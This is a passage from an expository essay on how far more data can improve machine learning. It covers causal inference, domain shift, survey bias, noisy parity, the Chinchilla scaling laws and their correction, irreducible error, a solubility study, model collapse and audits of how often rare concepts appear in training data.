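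Real data are much more regular. Goldblum and colleagues applied networks designed for photographs to tables of data from unrelated fields, including ad clicks and flight delays. The tables still had enough structure for the networks to compress the labels. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences with shorter formulas, and so did untrained models of the same design, whose parameters were still random. The preference for simplicity therefore comes at least partly from the networks' design, so neither a person nor a larger training set has to supply it for each new task.

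That answers the no-free-lunch theorem but not Goodman's problem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and in a language where "grue" is a basic word, the grue rule is the shorter one. Changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, so the choice hardly matters for a large and complicated body of data, but it can determine which of two short rules is shorter. A simple rule can also be wrong, as "animal on grass" is. And we have only observed that past data were compressible, so Hume's question about the future still applies.

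### Bread and illness

A simple version of the bakery example from the first section shows what observation leaves out about causes. Let X be 1 if a person eats dark bread and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the person falls ill and 0 if not. Half of all people eat dark bread. Of those who do, 70% fall ill, compared with 30% of the others.

Perhaps the bread is responsible, and raises anyone's risk from 30% to 70%. Or perhaps the bread is harmless and poverty is responsible. On this second account, half the people are poor, the poor all eat dark bread and nobody else does, and poor people have a 70% risk because of cold houses and dirty water. Both accounts predict the same records:

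| | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Dark bread | 35% | 15% |
| White bread | 15% | 35% |

Suppose that a town gives everyone dark bread. If the bread causes the illness, 70% of the town will fall ill. If poverty does, the poor half will still have a 70% risk and the other half a 30% risk, so 50% will fall ill. A billion more records would not show which prediction is right, because every record is equally likely under both explanations. Researchers could settle the question by giving dark bread to 100 people chosen at random. They would expect about 70 cases if bread causes the illness and about 50 if poverty does, and chance rarely produces a gap that large.

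The records do narrow the possibilities. Half the population already eats dark bread and would go on as before, and the people in that half who fall ill make up 35% of the whole population. Nobody knows how the other half would respond to dark bread. Anywhere from none to all of them could fall ill, so if everyone ate dark bread, between 35% and 85% of the population would fall ill. Without further assumptions, no amount of observation can narrow that range.

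Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had distinguished three layers of questions, about seeing (how likely is illness among people who eat dark bread?), doing (how many would fall ill if we gave it to everyone?) and imagining (would this patient have stayed well on white bread?). Bareinboim and colleagues describe the world by a structural causal model, which has a rule for computing each recorded variable from other variables and unrecorded background factors. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost all such models, complete information about one layer leaves questions in the layers above it open. Exceptions exist, but a model picked at random would have zero probability of being one.

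Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose a perfect experiment finds that half of the people given dark bread fall ill, and so do half of those given white bread. The type of bread may make no difference to anyone. Or dark bread may make half the population ill while white bread makes the other half ill. If a woman fell ill after eating dark bread, white bread would also have made her ill under the first explanation, but she would have stayed well on it under the second. Repeating the experiment on more people can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same percentages.

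The theorem is less restrictive than it may sound, because partial knowledge of causes can make up for missing experiments. If researchers know that poverty is the only thing that affects both diet and illness, they can compare equally poor people who eat different bread, without running an experiment. They do need at least a few poor people who eat white bread, and the example above has none. Bareinboim and colleagues present rules for working out when such knowledge is enough. They also quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "no causes in, no causes out". The causal knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the observations. This is true for both epidemiologists and neural networks, but an epidemiologist can also run an experiment by giving people different bread.

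### Experiments in the training text

A language model does not run experiments as it trains on text, but the text includes many reports by people who have. The sentence "patients who received the drug at random recovered sooner" describes the result of an intervention, even though the model is trained to predict it like any other string of words. A model that learns such sentences has causal information, so the hierarchy theorem does not stop it from answering causal questions correctly.

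In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that this happens and think it explains away the models' success. They conjecture that when a language model gets a causal question right, its training text contained correlations between statements of causal facts, and the model is reciting from that text. They conclude that language models "cannot be causal", and report evidence that the models of the time were poor even at this recitation.

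Whether that is a serious limit depends on the question. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer also learned it from text, and we still accept their answer. The limit matters when nobody has run or written up the relevant experiment, because a model then has no answer to recite and needs some method for finding one.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) gives some reason to think that a model can learn such a method too. The learners it studied received only passive data during training but could act when tested. The paper reports that they could learn strategies for discovering and using causes, particularly when the training data included explanations. It also notes that active learning can be much more effective, that confounding (a hidden common cause, like poverty in the bread example) remains a problem for passive learners, and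 that the settings it studied involved simplifying assumptions.

Both papers are from 2023, so they provide little evidence about current models. Many models now write and run programs, and a model that changes one line of a program, reruns it and compares the results is doing an experiment, at least on software. A good test would use a made-up causal system that no text describes. If a model given only observations stays uncertain between explanations that fit them equally well, and then picks the intervention that would distinguish them, it is doing more than reciting. Zečević and colleagues have the better explanation if the model instead confidently names a cause that merely resembles something in a textbook.

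### When the new cases come from elsewhere

Photographs of cows on beaches are an example of distribution shift, and mathematicians have a way to describe how much harm a shift can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users (the source) and then has to work for a new user (the target). They prove that, with high probability,

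target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ.

The source error is how often the filter is wrong about existing users' email. More labeled email from those users reduces it to the lowest level this kind of filter can reach.

Half the divergence is the largest gap, across all pairs of filters the learner could have chosen, between how often the two filters disagree on existing users' email and how often they disagree on the new user's. If two filters disagree on 2% of existing users' email and 14% of the new user's, half the divergence is at least 12 percentage points. Existing users' email barely distinguishes these two filters, but choosing the wrong one could matter a good deal to the new user. Green and grue are the extreme case, since they agree on every emerald from before 2030.

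The sampling term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from samples of both users' email, which don't need labels. It shrinks as both samples grow, so collecting only old email eventually stops helping. It grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of possible filters is. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million emails from each side, the term adds about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a VC dimension of a billion, which is plausible for a modern network, it would still add about 95 points after a trillion emails from each side. The formula is therefore useless for forecasting the error of large networks, but it still separates the possible sources of that error.

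The last term, λ, is the best single filter's error on one side plus its error on the other. Suppose that newsletters make up 5% of everyone's email, and that existing users want them but the new user considers them spam. A filter that looks only at the message must get newsletters wrong for one side, so λ is at least 5%, and no amount of email from either side will reduce it. The remedy is to add information to each example by telling the filter who the recipient is.

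Suppose the source error is 3%, half the divergence is 12 points and λ is 5%. Ignoring the sampling term, the new user's error is at most 20%. Unlimited old email could remove the 3%, leaving a guarantee of 17%. But this is an upper bound, and the actual error may be far lower. The old email may not distinguish between two rules, and a filter may happen to choose the better one, perhaps because it favors simpler rules. So the formula limits what same-source data can guarantee, but it does not prove that a model will fail on new cases. Critics who cite distribution shift sometimes confuse the two.

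Data from the target help most. Even unlabelled messages are useful, because an engineer can train a second program to guess whether each message came from the source or the target. If it does little better than chance, that kind of program can't detect a difference between the two. If the new user also labels a few messages, the learner can give them extra weight. The more weight they get, the less the divergence and λ matter, but a few messages give a noisy estimate. In an experiment on judging whether reviews were positive, Ben-David and colleagues found that an intermediate weighting did better than using only source data, using only target data or counting every example equally. Data from more sources can also help before any target data are available, if some of those sources turn out to resemble the target.

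### Who gets into the data

A survey has a similar problem when the people who answer it differ from those who don't. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, found an exact formula for the resulting error. If a survey records n people out of a population of N and uses their average to estimate the average for everyone, then

error = correlation × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation.

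The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and the square root measures how much of the population is missing. The correlation is between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded that person. In a properly random sample of a large population, this correlation is very close to zero. The formula only rearranges the definition of an average, so it holds however people came to respond, provided they answer truthfully.

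Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election, which many polls had led people to expect Donald Trump to lose. He guessed, very roughly, that all the late polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. For the correlation he used −0.005, meaning that people who planned to vote for Trump were very slightly less likely to respond. The square root is about 9.95 and the standard deviation about 0.5, so the formula gives an error of roughly −2.5 percentage points. A random sample of only 400 people would typically be about that far off. The standard margin of error for 2.3 million responses is less than a tenth of a point, so anyone who relied on it would have been very confident in a wrong estimate.

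A small difference in response rates is enough to cause this. If 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05% of everyone else does, an evenly split electorate looks like 47.5% to 52.5%. Asking more people in the same way doesn't help. If 9.5% of Trump's supporters and 10.5% of the others respond, the poll has ten times as many people and still shows 47.5%. The square root in the formula gets smaller as n grows, but the correlation has grown in magnitude to about −0.017, which cancels the improvement.

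Meng's estimate of the correlation comes from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. He compared the answers of 35,829 respondents, whom public records confirmed as voters, with the actual vote in each state. For Trump, the correlation was negative almost everywhere and centred near −0.005, while for Clinton it was centred near zero. If Trump's supporters were reluctant to respond, the error measured in standard errors should grow with the square root of a state's number of voters. The estimated exponent was 0.44, give or take 0.09, which is close to the 0.5 expected from such reluctance, whereas an unbiased survey would give 0. Meng used unweighted answers because he wanted to measure who responds. Pollsters usually adjust their figures, so his calculation shows how fragile the raw data were and does not measure the error of the published polls.

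Nobody could have found the correlation from the poll itself, since everyone in a poll has responded to it. One needs an outside benchmark, and elections are unusual in supplying one. Vaccination records are another. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys from the first half of 2021 with the count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

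| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The CDC's count may also be wrong, but even if it was off by 5%, the survey's estimate would still have been at least 14 percentage points too high.

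Education explains part of the overestimate. In late March, adults with at most a high-school education made up 39% of the population but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its designers had adjusted for age and gender, and these adults were less likely to have had the vaccine. But the Household Pulse did adjust for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Reweighting can't fully remove the bias when people's willingness to respond depends on something the survey doesn't record.

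Axios-Ipsos recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. In one round, only 21 of about 1,000 respondents came from this offline group, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point. They broadened the sample's coverage while adding very little to its size. Small surveys are not automatically better, though. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues looked at also missed the benchmark.

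A large enough share of the population can also make up for some bias. Meng compares a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate to administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the better average unless the correlation between being included and the quantity being averaged is about 26 times as strong in the records as in the survey. This advantage depends on the share covered, and a billion documents may be a small share of what people know or do.

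The formula concerns averages, so it doesn't directly give a language model's error. But much of the text on the web exists because somebody chose to write it. Diners who had a wonderful or terrible meal are probably more likely to post a review than those who had an ordinary one. A model trained on more reviews will get better at predicting what reviewers write, but it may remain just as wrong about what a meal is usually like. Medical journals have a similar bias if they prefer to publish experiments that worked, which weakens the argument that language models can get their causal knowledge from text.

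### Enough data but not enough time

Sometimes the data do determine the answer, but nobody knows how to find it in a reasonable time. The standard case is noisy parity. Each example is a row of 100 random zeros and ones with a label. Someone has secretly chosen some of the 100 positions, and the label is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a one, and 0 otherwise. A random 10% of the labels are then flipped. No one can predict the flips, so an error of 10% is irreducible. The task is to find the secret positions.

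Without the flips, this is easy, because each example is an equation and a computer can solve a hundred or so of them almost instantly. With the flips, 400 examples still contain enough information to identify the correct set of positions. That set agrees with about 360 of the labels, while any other set agrees with about 200, and the chance that even one of the others gets close to 360 by luck is negligible. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 40 billion years to check them all.

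A learner also cannot get gradually closer to the answer. A set that is wrong about one position agrees with half the labels, just as a set that is wrong about fifty does. The usual method of training makes small adjustments that reduce the error, so it gets almost no guidance until it finds the right set by chance.

More examples help a little. In 2003 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published a method that is faster than checking every set, but the time and the number of examples it needs still grow almost exponentially with the number of bits. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but cryptographers have searched hard for one without success, and they now base some of their codes on the assumption that none exists.

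Other kinds of data make the problem easy. Suppose the learner can choose its own rows and submits one that is all zeros except for a one in position 37. Apart from the flips, the label is 1 only if position 37 is in the secret set. Submitting the row 15 times and taking the majority label corrects for the flips, as long as each label is flipped independently. Doing this for every position takes 1,500 submissions and gives the learner more than a 99% chance of knowing the whole set. Examples that show intermediate steps would also work. If each row also showed, at every position, whether the count so far was odd or even, the learner could identify the secret set from the positions where this changed.

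Secure encryption is the practical case. A few pages of text and their encrypted versions are usually enough to determine the key in principle, but a model could train on millions of such pages without being able to decrypt the next one. Cipher designers make sure that a nearly correct key is no better than a random one. In most tasks people care about, partial knowledge is more useful. Someone who knows half of French grammar, for example, can understand a good deal of French. Ben-David and colleagues remark that finding the rule with the fewest errors is intractable for most reasonable sets of rules, but they get useful results by minimising an easier substitute. A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case is therefore weak evidence about translation or driving. It is also no evidence that people have an advantage, since they can't solve noisy parity from random examples either.

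## Learning curves: what happens to error as data grow

The proofs so far don't establish how quickly real models improve with more data. Engineers measure this by training the same kind of model on different amounts of data, testing each trained model on the same held-out examples, and plotting error against the amount of data in a graph called a learning curve. They then choose a formula with a few constants and adjust the constants to match the measured points as closely as possible. A fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or computation is called a scaling law.

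For language models, the error is usually the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in the held-out text. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens, since e² is about 7.4.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. It shares its name with Chinchilla, a model they then built with its help:

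loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for limited model size and the third is the penalty for limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is constant, so it is the loss the formula predicts for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the 2022 constants were wrong. The team did not have the original results, so they recovered 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The 2022 constants fitted these points poorly because the original software had stopped searching for the best fit too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors later confirmed. The same fault made the 2022 confidence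 intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Reduction in the data term from ten times the data | 48% | 57% |
| Data needed to cut the data term tenfold | about 3,200 times as much | about 540 times as much |

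Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is 1.97. The constant term contributes 1.82, and the terms for model size and data contribute about 0.08 each. If the model stayed the same size, ten times the data would lower the loss to 1.93, and unlimited data would lower it to 1.90.

According to the formula, each tenfold increase in data removes 57% of the error the data term still contributes, so improvement never quite stops, even though the curve looks saturated on an ordinary graph. But each step takes ten times as much data as the last and reduces error by less than half as much. A perfect learner's curve would also flatten once it had learned everything there was to learn, so testing Larson's saturation claim means finding out what the remaining error consists of.

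### Deriving the exponent from language

Hutter derived an exponent like β from the long tail of a collection of separate items. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues tried to derive one from measurable properties of text.

Their argument starts from the fact that a word is a better clue to the words just after it than to words much further on. Suppose the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−b. A correlation estimated from P tokens has a random error of about 1/√P, so a learner can't detect a correlation much weaker than that. Setting n^−b equal to 1/√P shows that the learner can make use of context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2b)). More context makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^−g. Substituting the distance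 for n gives a loss that falls towards its limit as

P^(−g/(2b)).

TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, had measured values of g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.185. The exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.141. Ten times the data should therefore remove about 35% of the reducible loss on the stories and 28% on the articles. The learning curves of small language models trained from scratch agreed well with these predictions.

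The exponents are much smaller than Chinchilla's 0.37, but they are not directly comparable with it. The texts differ, and Cagnetta and colleagues scaled their measured losses without first subtracting a floor, which makes a curve look less steep. They also used trained models to estimate g, because counting every long context would take far too much text. They therefore could not measure the exponent from the text alone, although different kinds of model gave similar values.

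This theory bears on Larson's example of a company name whose only clue appears three sentences earlier. A language model can learn to use that clue. More data from the same source can help a model extract more from its input, but based on the TinyStories figures, detecting a clue ten times as far away takes about 58 times as much text. The experiments tested this only up to a few tens of tokens, while current models handle contexts of more than 100,000.

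### Error that no amount of data removes

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make given the same inputs. In a story, the next word after "She opened the letter from her" might be "mother" or "bank", and even a reader with perfect knowledge of English couldn't be sure which. E is meant to estimate this error from a learning curve.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a limit for each task. The model receives an input X and should produce an output Y, but some information relevant to Y may be missing from X. The reliability ceiling, R*, is the share of the uncertainty about Y that X removes:

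R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is the amount by which the input reduces it. Suppose a model has to predict which of eight dishes a diner will order, and all eight are equally likely. That is three bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no questions would identify the dish. If the prompt reveals that the diner is vegetarian and four dishes contain meat, one bit is gone and the ceiling is one third. (This is a share of uncertainty, not an accuracy. The best guess would be right a quarter of the time.)

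No model can beat the ceiling, because it computes its answer from the prompt, perhaps with random choices unrelated to the diner. Two vegetarians with different tastes produce the same prompt, so the model can't tell them apart. Processing the prompt can lose information about the order but can't add any, a result called the data processing inequality. The inequality holds for any design, number of parameters or amount of training.

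Majumdar splits the gap between the ceiling and perfect reliability into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from missing information that someone could supply. If a list of the diner's allergies rules out two of the remaining dishes, adding it to the prompt raises the ceiling to two thirds. The subjective gap comes from questions with no settled answer, such as which of the last two dishes the diner will pick on a whim, and it remains. Looking things up, asking the user a question or running a calculation can close at most the resolvable gap.

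The theorem gives part of Larson's empirical constraint a firm basis, but it concerns the information a model has when it answers rather than what it saw in training. The question "What is the capital of Mongolia?" has one answer, so its ceiling is 100% even for a model that never read about Mongolia. More training data could help that model get closer to the ceiling. Majumdar blurs this distinction by listing missing world knowledge among the reasons factual questions have a lower ceiling. The theorem also applies to a waiter who knows only that the diner is vegetarian.

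A floor in the loss also need not limit how useful a model is. Two programs can do the same job with different variable names. No model can predict which names a programmer will choose, so the loss on code stays above zero even if every program the model writes is correct. Majumdar therefore treats a fully specified programming task as having a ceiling of 100%, as long as any program that passes the tests counts as correct.

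As evidence, he used benchmarks on which the best models' scores had bunched together. Scores had stalled well below full marks on most writing benchmarks, but only near full marks on the mathematics benchmarks. The theory predicts this pattern, but scores would also bunch together below full marks if the models shared a weakness. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, similarly argues that the task and its feedback limit progress. The lowest of Zhao's five levels covers tasks in which competing hypotheses produce identical observations, so no amount of data helps. The highest covers tasks such as checking a proof, where every answer can be verified immediately.

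Many tasks mix predictable cases with unpredictable ones. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model when each case has its own amount of noise and a few cases have a great deal. The model gets k attempts at each case, and a perfect checker recognises a success. The failure rate falls as a power of k. More training data makes it fall faster with k, until the noisiest cases dominate and the exponent stops rising. Average error can therefore keep improving even when further training does very little for a group of cases.

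### The solubility study

Nobody knows how unpredictable English is, so it is hard to check whether E is irreducible. A cleaner test is possible in chemistry, because laboratories repeat each other's measurements, and the differences between their results show how much of a model's error could be noise.

In *SC3*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied solubility, or how much of a compound dissolves in a given solvent at a given temperature. They measured errors on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where an error of 0.3 means a factor of two. Their data, cleaned from a public database, contained 101,535 measurements of 1,327 compounds in 206 solvents. Chemists often put the noise in such measurements at 0.6 to 0.8, so the best models seemed close to the limit set by noise. But for 481 combinations of compound and solvent that more than one laboratory had measured, the average disagreement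 was only 0.106. The best of 31 models had an error of 0.56 on compounds it had never seen, about five times the disagreement between laboratories.

To find out whether more data would close this gap, they trained four models on seven fractions of the training set, from 5% to all of it. One model was a collection of decision trees and the others were neural networks of three sizes. They then fitted the curve

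error = a/N^b + c,

where N is the number of training measurements and c is the predicted error with unlimited data of the same kind. They compared c with the noise in repeated measurements from each test set:

| Test set | c, across the four models | Measurement noise |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations in 25 familiar solvents | 0.44 to 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 161 solvents absent from training | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.03 |

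On a third test set, of new compounds on which laboratories closely agreed, the gap reached 0.80 for one model. But the curves for this set were almost flat from the start, so their fitted constants mean little. The formula fitted the other curves well, and all of them levelled off far above the noise. For the decision trees in familiar solvents, it predicts that ten times as many measurements would reduce the error from about 0.488 to 0.481.

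Ramani and colleagues conclude that the problem is how the models represent molecules, not the volume of data. They have some good evidence for this. One learning method had an error of 0.59 on new compounds when given a list of chemical properties such as polarity, but 0.77 when given a code for the fragments that make up each molecule. Making the neural network about 30 times larger did not lower its error floor.

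But the last few points on each curve are weak evidence about how adding thousands of new compounds would affect the error. The training set's 61,403 measurements cover only 6,840 combinations of compound and solvent, each at about nine temperatures on average. If every combination had exactly nine measurements, a random fifth of the data would already include about 87% of the combinations, and two fifths would include about 99%. Those last points therefore mainly show the effect of adding temperatures for combinations already in the training data.

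The same study also tried wider data. The researchers trained the smallest network on about a million energies that other chemists had computed from quantum mechanics, covering 11,029 compounds and 284 solvents, before training it on the solubility measurements. This reduced its error in unfamiliar solvents from 0.672 to 0.653. When they held the temperature constant, the improvement was much larger, from 0.684 to 0.570. The molecular descriptions were the same throughout, so a poor representation can't account for the whole gap. Even with the wider data, the error did not come near the noise.

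Larson is right about these four models if "more data" means more measurements of the same kind. But the error floor depended on the learner, and both better descriptions and wider data lowered the error. The study therefore does not support his broader conclusion about data-driven learning. Nobody has shown that the remaining error is beyond all machine learning, and the noise measurements suggest there is a lot left to learn.

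### Predicting beyond the measured range

The solubility floors lie close to the measured errors, so estimating them takes only a short extrapolation. For language models, the distance is usually much greater. The two sets of Chinchilla constants show how quickly predictions can diverge. This table gives the predicted loss of a model so large that its size no longer matters:

| Training tokens | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
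|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| 100 billion | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 1 trillion | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| 100 trillion | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

At 10 billion tokens, the predictions are almost identical, but with unlimited data they differ by 0.12, which is more than the corrected formula's entire data term for Chinchilla. Over a short range of data sizes, a curve that falls slowly toward a low floor looks much like one that falls quickly toward a high floor.

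Better curve-fitting software does not fully solve this. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, looked for constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest computation in the data. Equally good fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. This was partly because the standard method failed to find the best constants. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

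The formula may also be wrong outside the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on runs left out of the fit. In one large collection, the formula's error was about 2.6 times as large for runs with more data than the fitted ones as for runs within the range. A revised formula more than halved the error on those larger datasets but was hardly better on the runs furthest outside the range. Majumdar derives a law in which only the scarcer resource matters, so adding data to a model that is too small would not reduce error until the model grew, whereas Chinchilla's formula always predicts some gain.

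Learning curves can also bend. In Levi's linear model, the error first falls at one rate, then rises to a peak when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters, and then falls at another rate. Someone who measured only the rise to the peak would conclude that more data increases error. For the layered grammar in the section on rare cases, the error instead stays on a long plateau and then drops steeply.

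Even an accurate prediction of the loss may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Suppose a medical report of 1,000 tokens contains one token that gives a drug's correct dose. If training raises the model's probability for that token from 10% to 90%, the average loss over the report falls by only about 0.002. Slightly better guesses at the wording of routine sentences would lower the loss just as much. Critics who point to a flat loss curve can therefore miss large gains on rare but important cases, and enthusiasts can wrongly infer such gains from a falling curve.

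A learning curve also depends on where the held-out examples come from. In the solubility study, a chemical language model with 3 billion parameters had the lowest error in familiar solvents, 0.44. The decision trees that did best on new compounds had an error of 0.49 in familiar solvents. On new compounds, the language model's error was 0.71 and the trees' was 0.56. Anyone who tested only on examples from the same source as the training data would therefore have chosen the model that does worse on new drugs.

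### How much text is left

Scaling laws set no upper limit on D, but the supply of human-written text is finite. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

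Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the whole stock would be about 20 times as much. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that increase would cut the data term by two thirds, but only from about 0.03 to 0.01. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the 500 billion tokens the formula was fitted on. The formula also gives only the average loss per token. If the distribution of facts had a heavy enough tail, Hutter's memoriser would still miss most of the rare facts it had missed before.

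Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over a text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass added less, and by about 40 passes another one added practically nothing. By the paper's fitted formula, repeating a text forever is worth about as much as having 16 times as much unique text. Repetition helps a model absorb facts that the text mentions only once or twice, but it cannot supply a birthday that the text never mentions.

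Models can also write new text in any quantity. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The rare parts of the original distribution disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly poor text. The researchers called this model collapse.

A simple calculation shows why rare cases disappear first. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training set exactly and then generates a training set of the same size for the next model. A fact that occurs once in the original set has a 37% chance of being absent from the first generated set by chance alone. Once it is absent, no later model can recover it. After ten generations, the probability that it has disappeared is about 84%, compared with less than one in ten million for a fact that occurs 100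 times in the original set. The frequency constraint therefore gets worse with each generation, even though no model makes a systematic mistake.

This assumes that developers discard the earlier data at each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers are more likely to add generated text to the data they already have. They proved that in linear regression, the error grows without limit if each generated set replaces the last, but stays below a fixed bound if the sets accumulate. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast. If developers keep the original text, its rare facts remain in the training data, though they make up a shrinking share of it.

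A model can avoid collapse and still not improve with more data. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), analysed regression on a mixture of real and generated data and found that even 1% of generated data could stop a larger training set from helping. If a fixed share of the examples comes from a model with systematic errors, more data gives the learner a more precise estimate of the mixture, including those errors. In this case, the saturation that Larson describes does follow from the data. Removing the faulty examples would help where a developer can check them, as in mathematics and programming. But there is usually no way to check an obscure birthday on a web page that a model may have written, so a larger crawl of the web may contain more text about rare facts without more evidence about them.

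## Comparing what models know with how often it appears in their training data

A learning curve averages over everything in a test, so it can keep falling while a model stays bad at rare things. To test the frequency constraint directly, researchers count how often each fact, concept or task occurs in a model's training data. They group the test questions by that count and compare the model's accuracy across the groups. They mostly do this with models whose developers have published the training data.

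### Pictures of rare things

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined 34 models that learn from captioned images. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with text and can then label a photograph by choosing the name that fits it best. The other 24 generate images from descriptions. The researchers counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, such as goldfish and brushing teeth, appeared in five training sets of up to 400 million images. They counted an image only if its caption contained the concept's name and a tagging program detected the concept in the picture.

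Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of percentage points. The table gives the accuracy of two networks of the same design, one trained on CC-3M (about 3 million images) and the other on LAION-400M (about 400 million).

| Examples found in the training set | CC-3M network | LAION-400M network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 51.8% |
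| 1 to 10 | 12.0% | 52.1% |
| 10 to 100 | 17.2% | 57.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 27.5% | 61.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 39.2% | 70.7% |

Excluding the top row, each tenfold increase in frequency adds about nine points for the CC-3M network and six for the LAION-400M network. The trend also held for a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images, and for models trained only on computer-generated pictures. It held again when six volunteers judged portraits of 360 public figures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion.

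The top row is harder to interpret. Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with a count of zero out of their main charts because zero counts are unreliable, but report results for them in an appendix. The CC-3M network did much worse on these concepts than on those with a few examples. The LAION-400M network did about equally well on both, and two other networks trained on LAION-400M did slightly better on the concepts with a count of zero.

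A count of zero means only that the method found no examples. The team set the tagging program to avoid false matches, even if it missed some real ones. A photograph of a red-necked grebe captioned "morning at the lake" would also not count. A set of 400 million images could easily contain grebes that the method missed. Alternatively, the network may have recognised the bird from its name and from pictures of other grebes, which is the sort of generalisation that critics doubt. The audit can't show which explanation is correct.

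Concepts with one to ten known examples make up a far smaller share of LAION-400M than of CC-3M, yet the network trained on LAION-400M recognises them more than four times as often. Examples missed in the count and differences in training may explain some of this gap. But the other images probably helped too, since a network that has seen many kinds of bird has less to learn about a new one. How well a model learns a concept therefore depends on more than the number of examples of it in the training data.

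Model size also matters. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts. A CLIP model with 151 million parameters scored 67% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and 42% on the rare concepts. A model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on the same data scored 80% and 64%, a smaller gap.

### Questions about rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did a similar audit of language models. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This is a rough measure. They checked 300 of the documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help.

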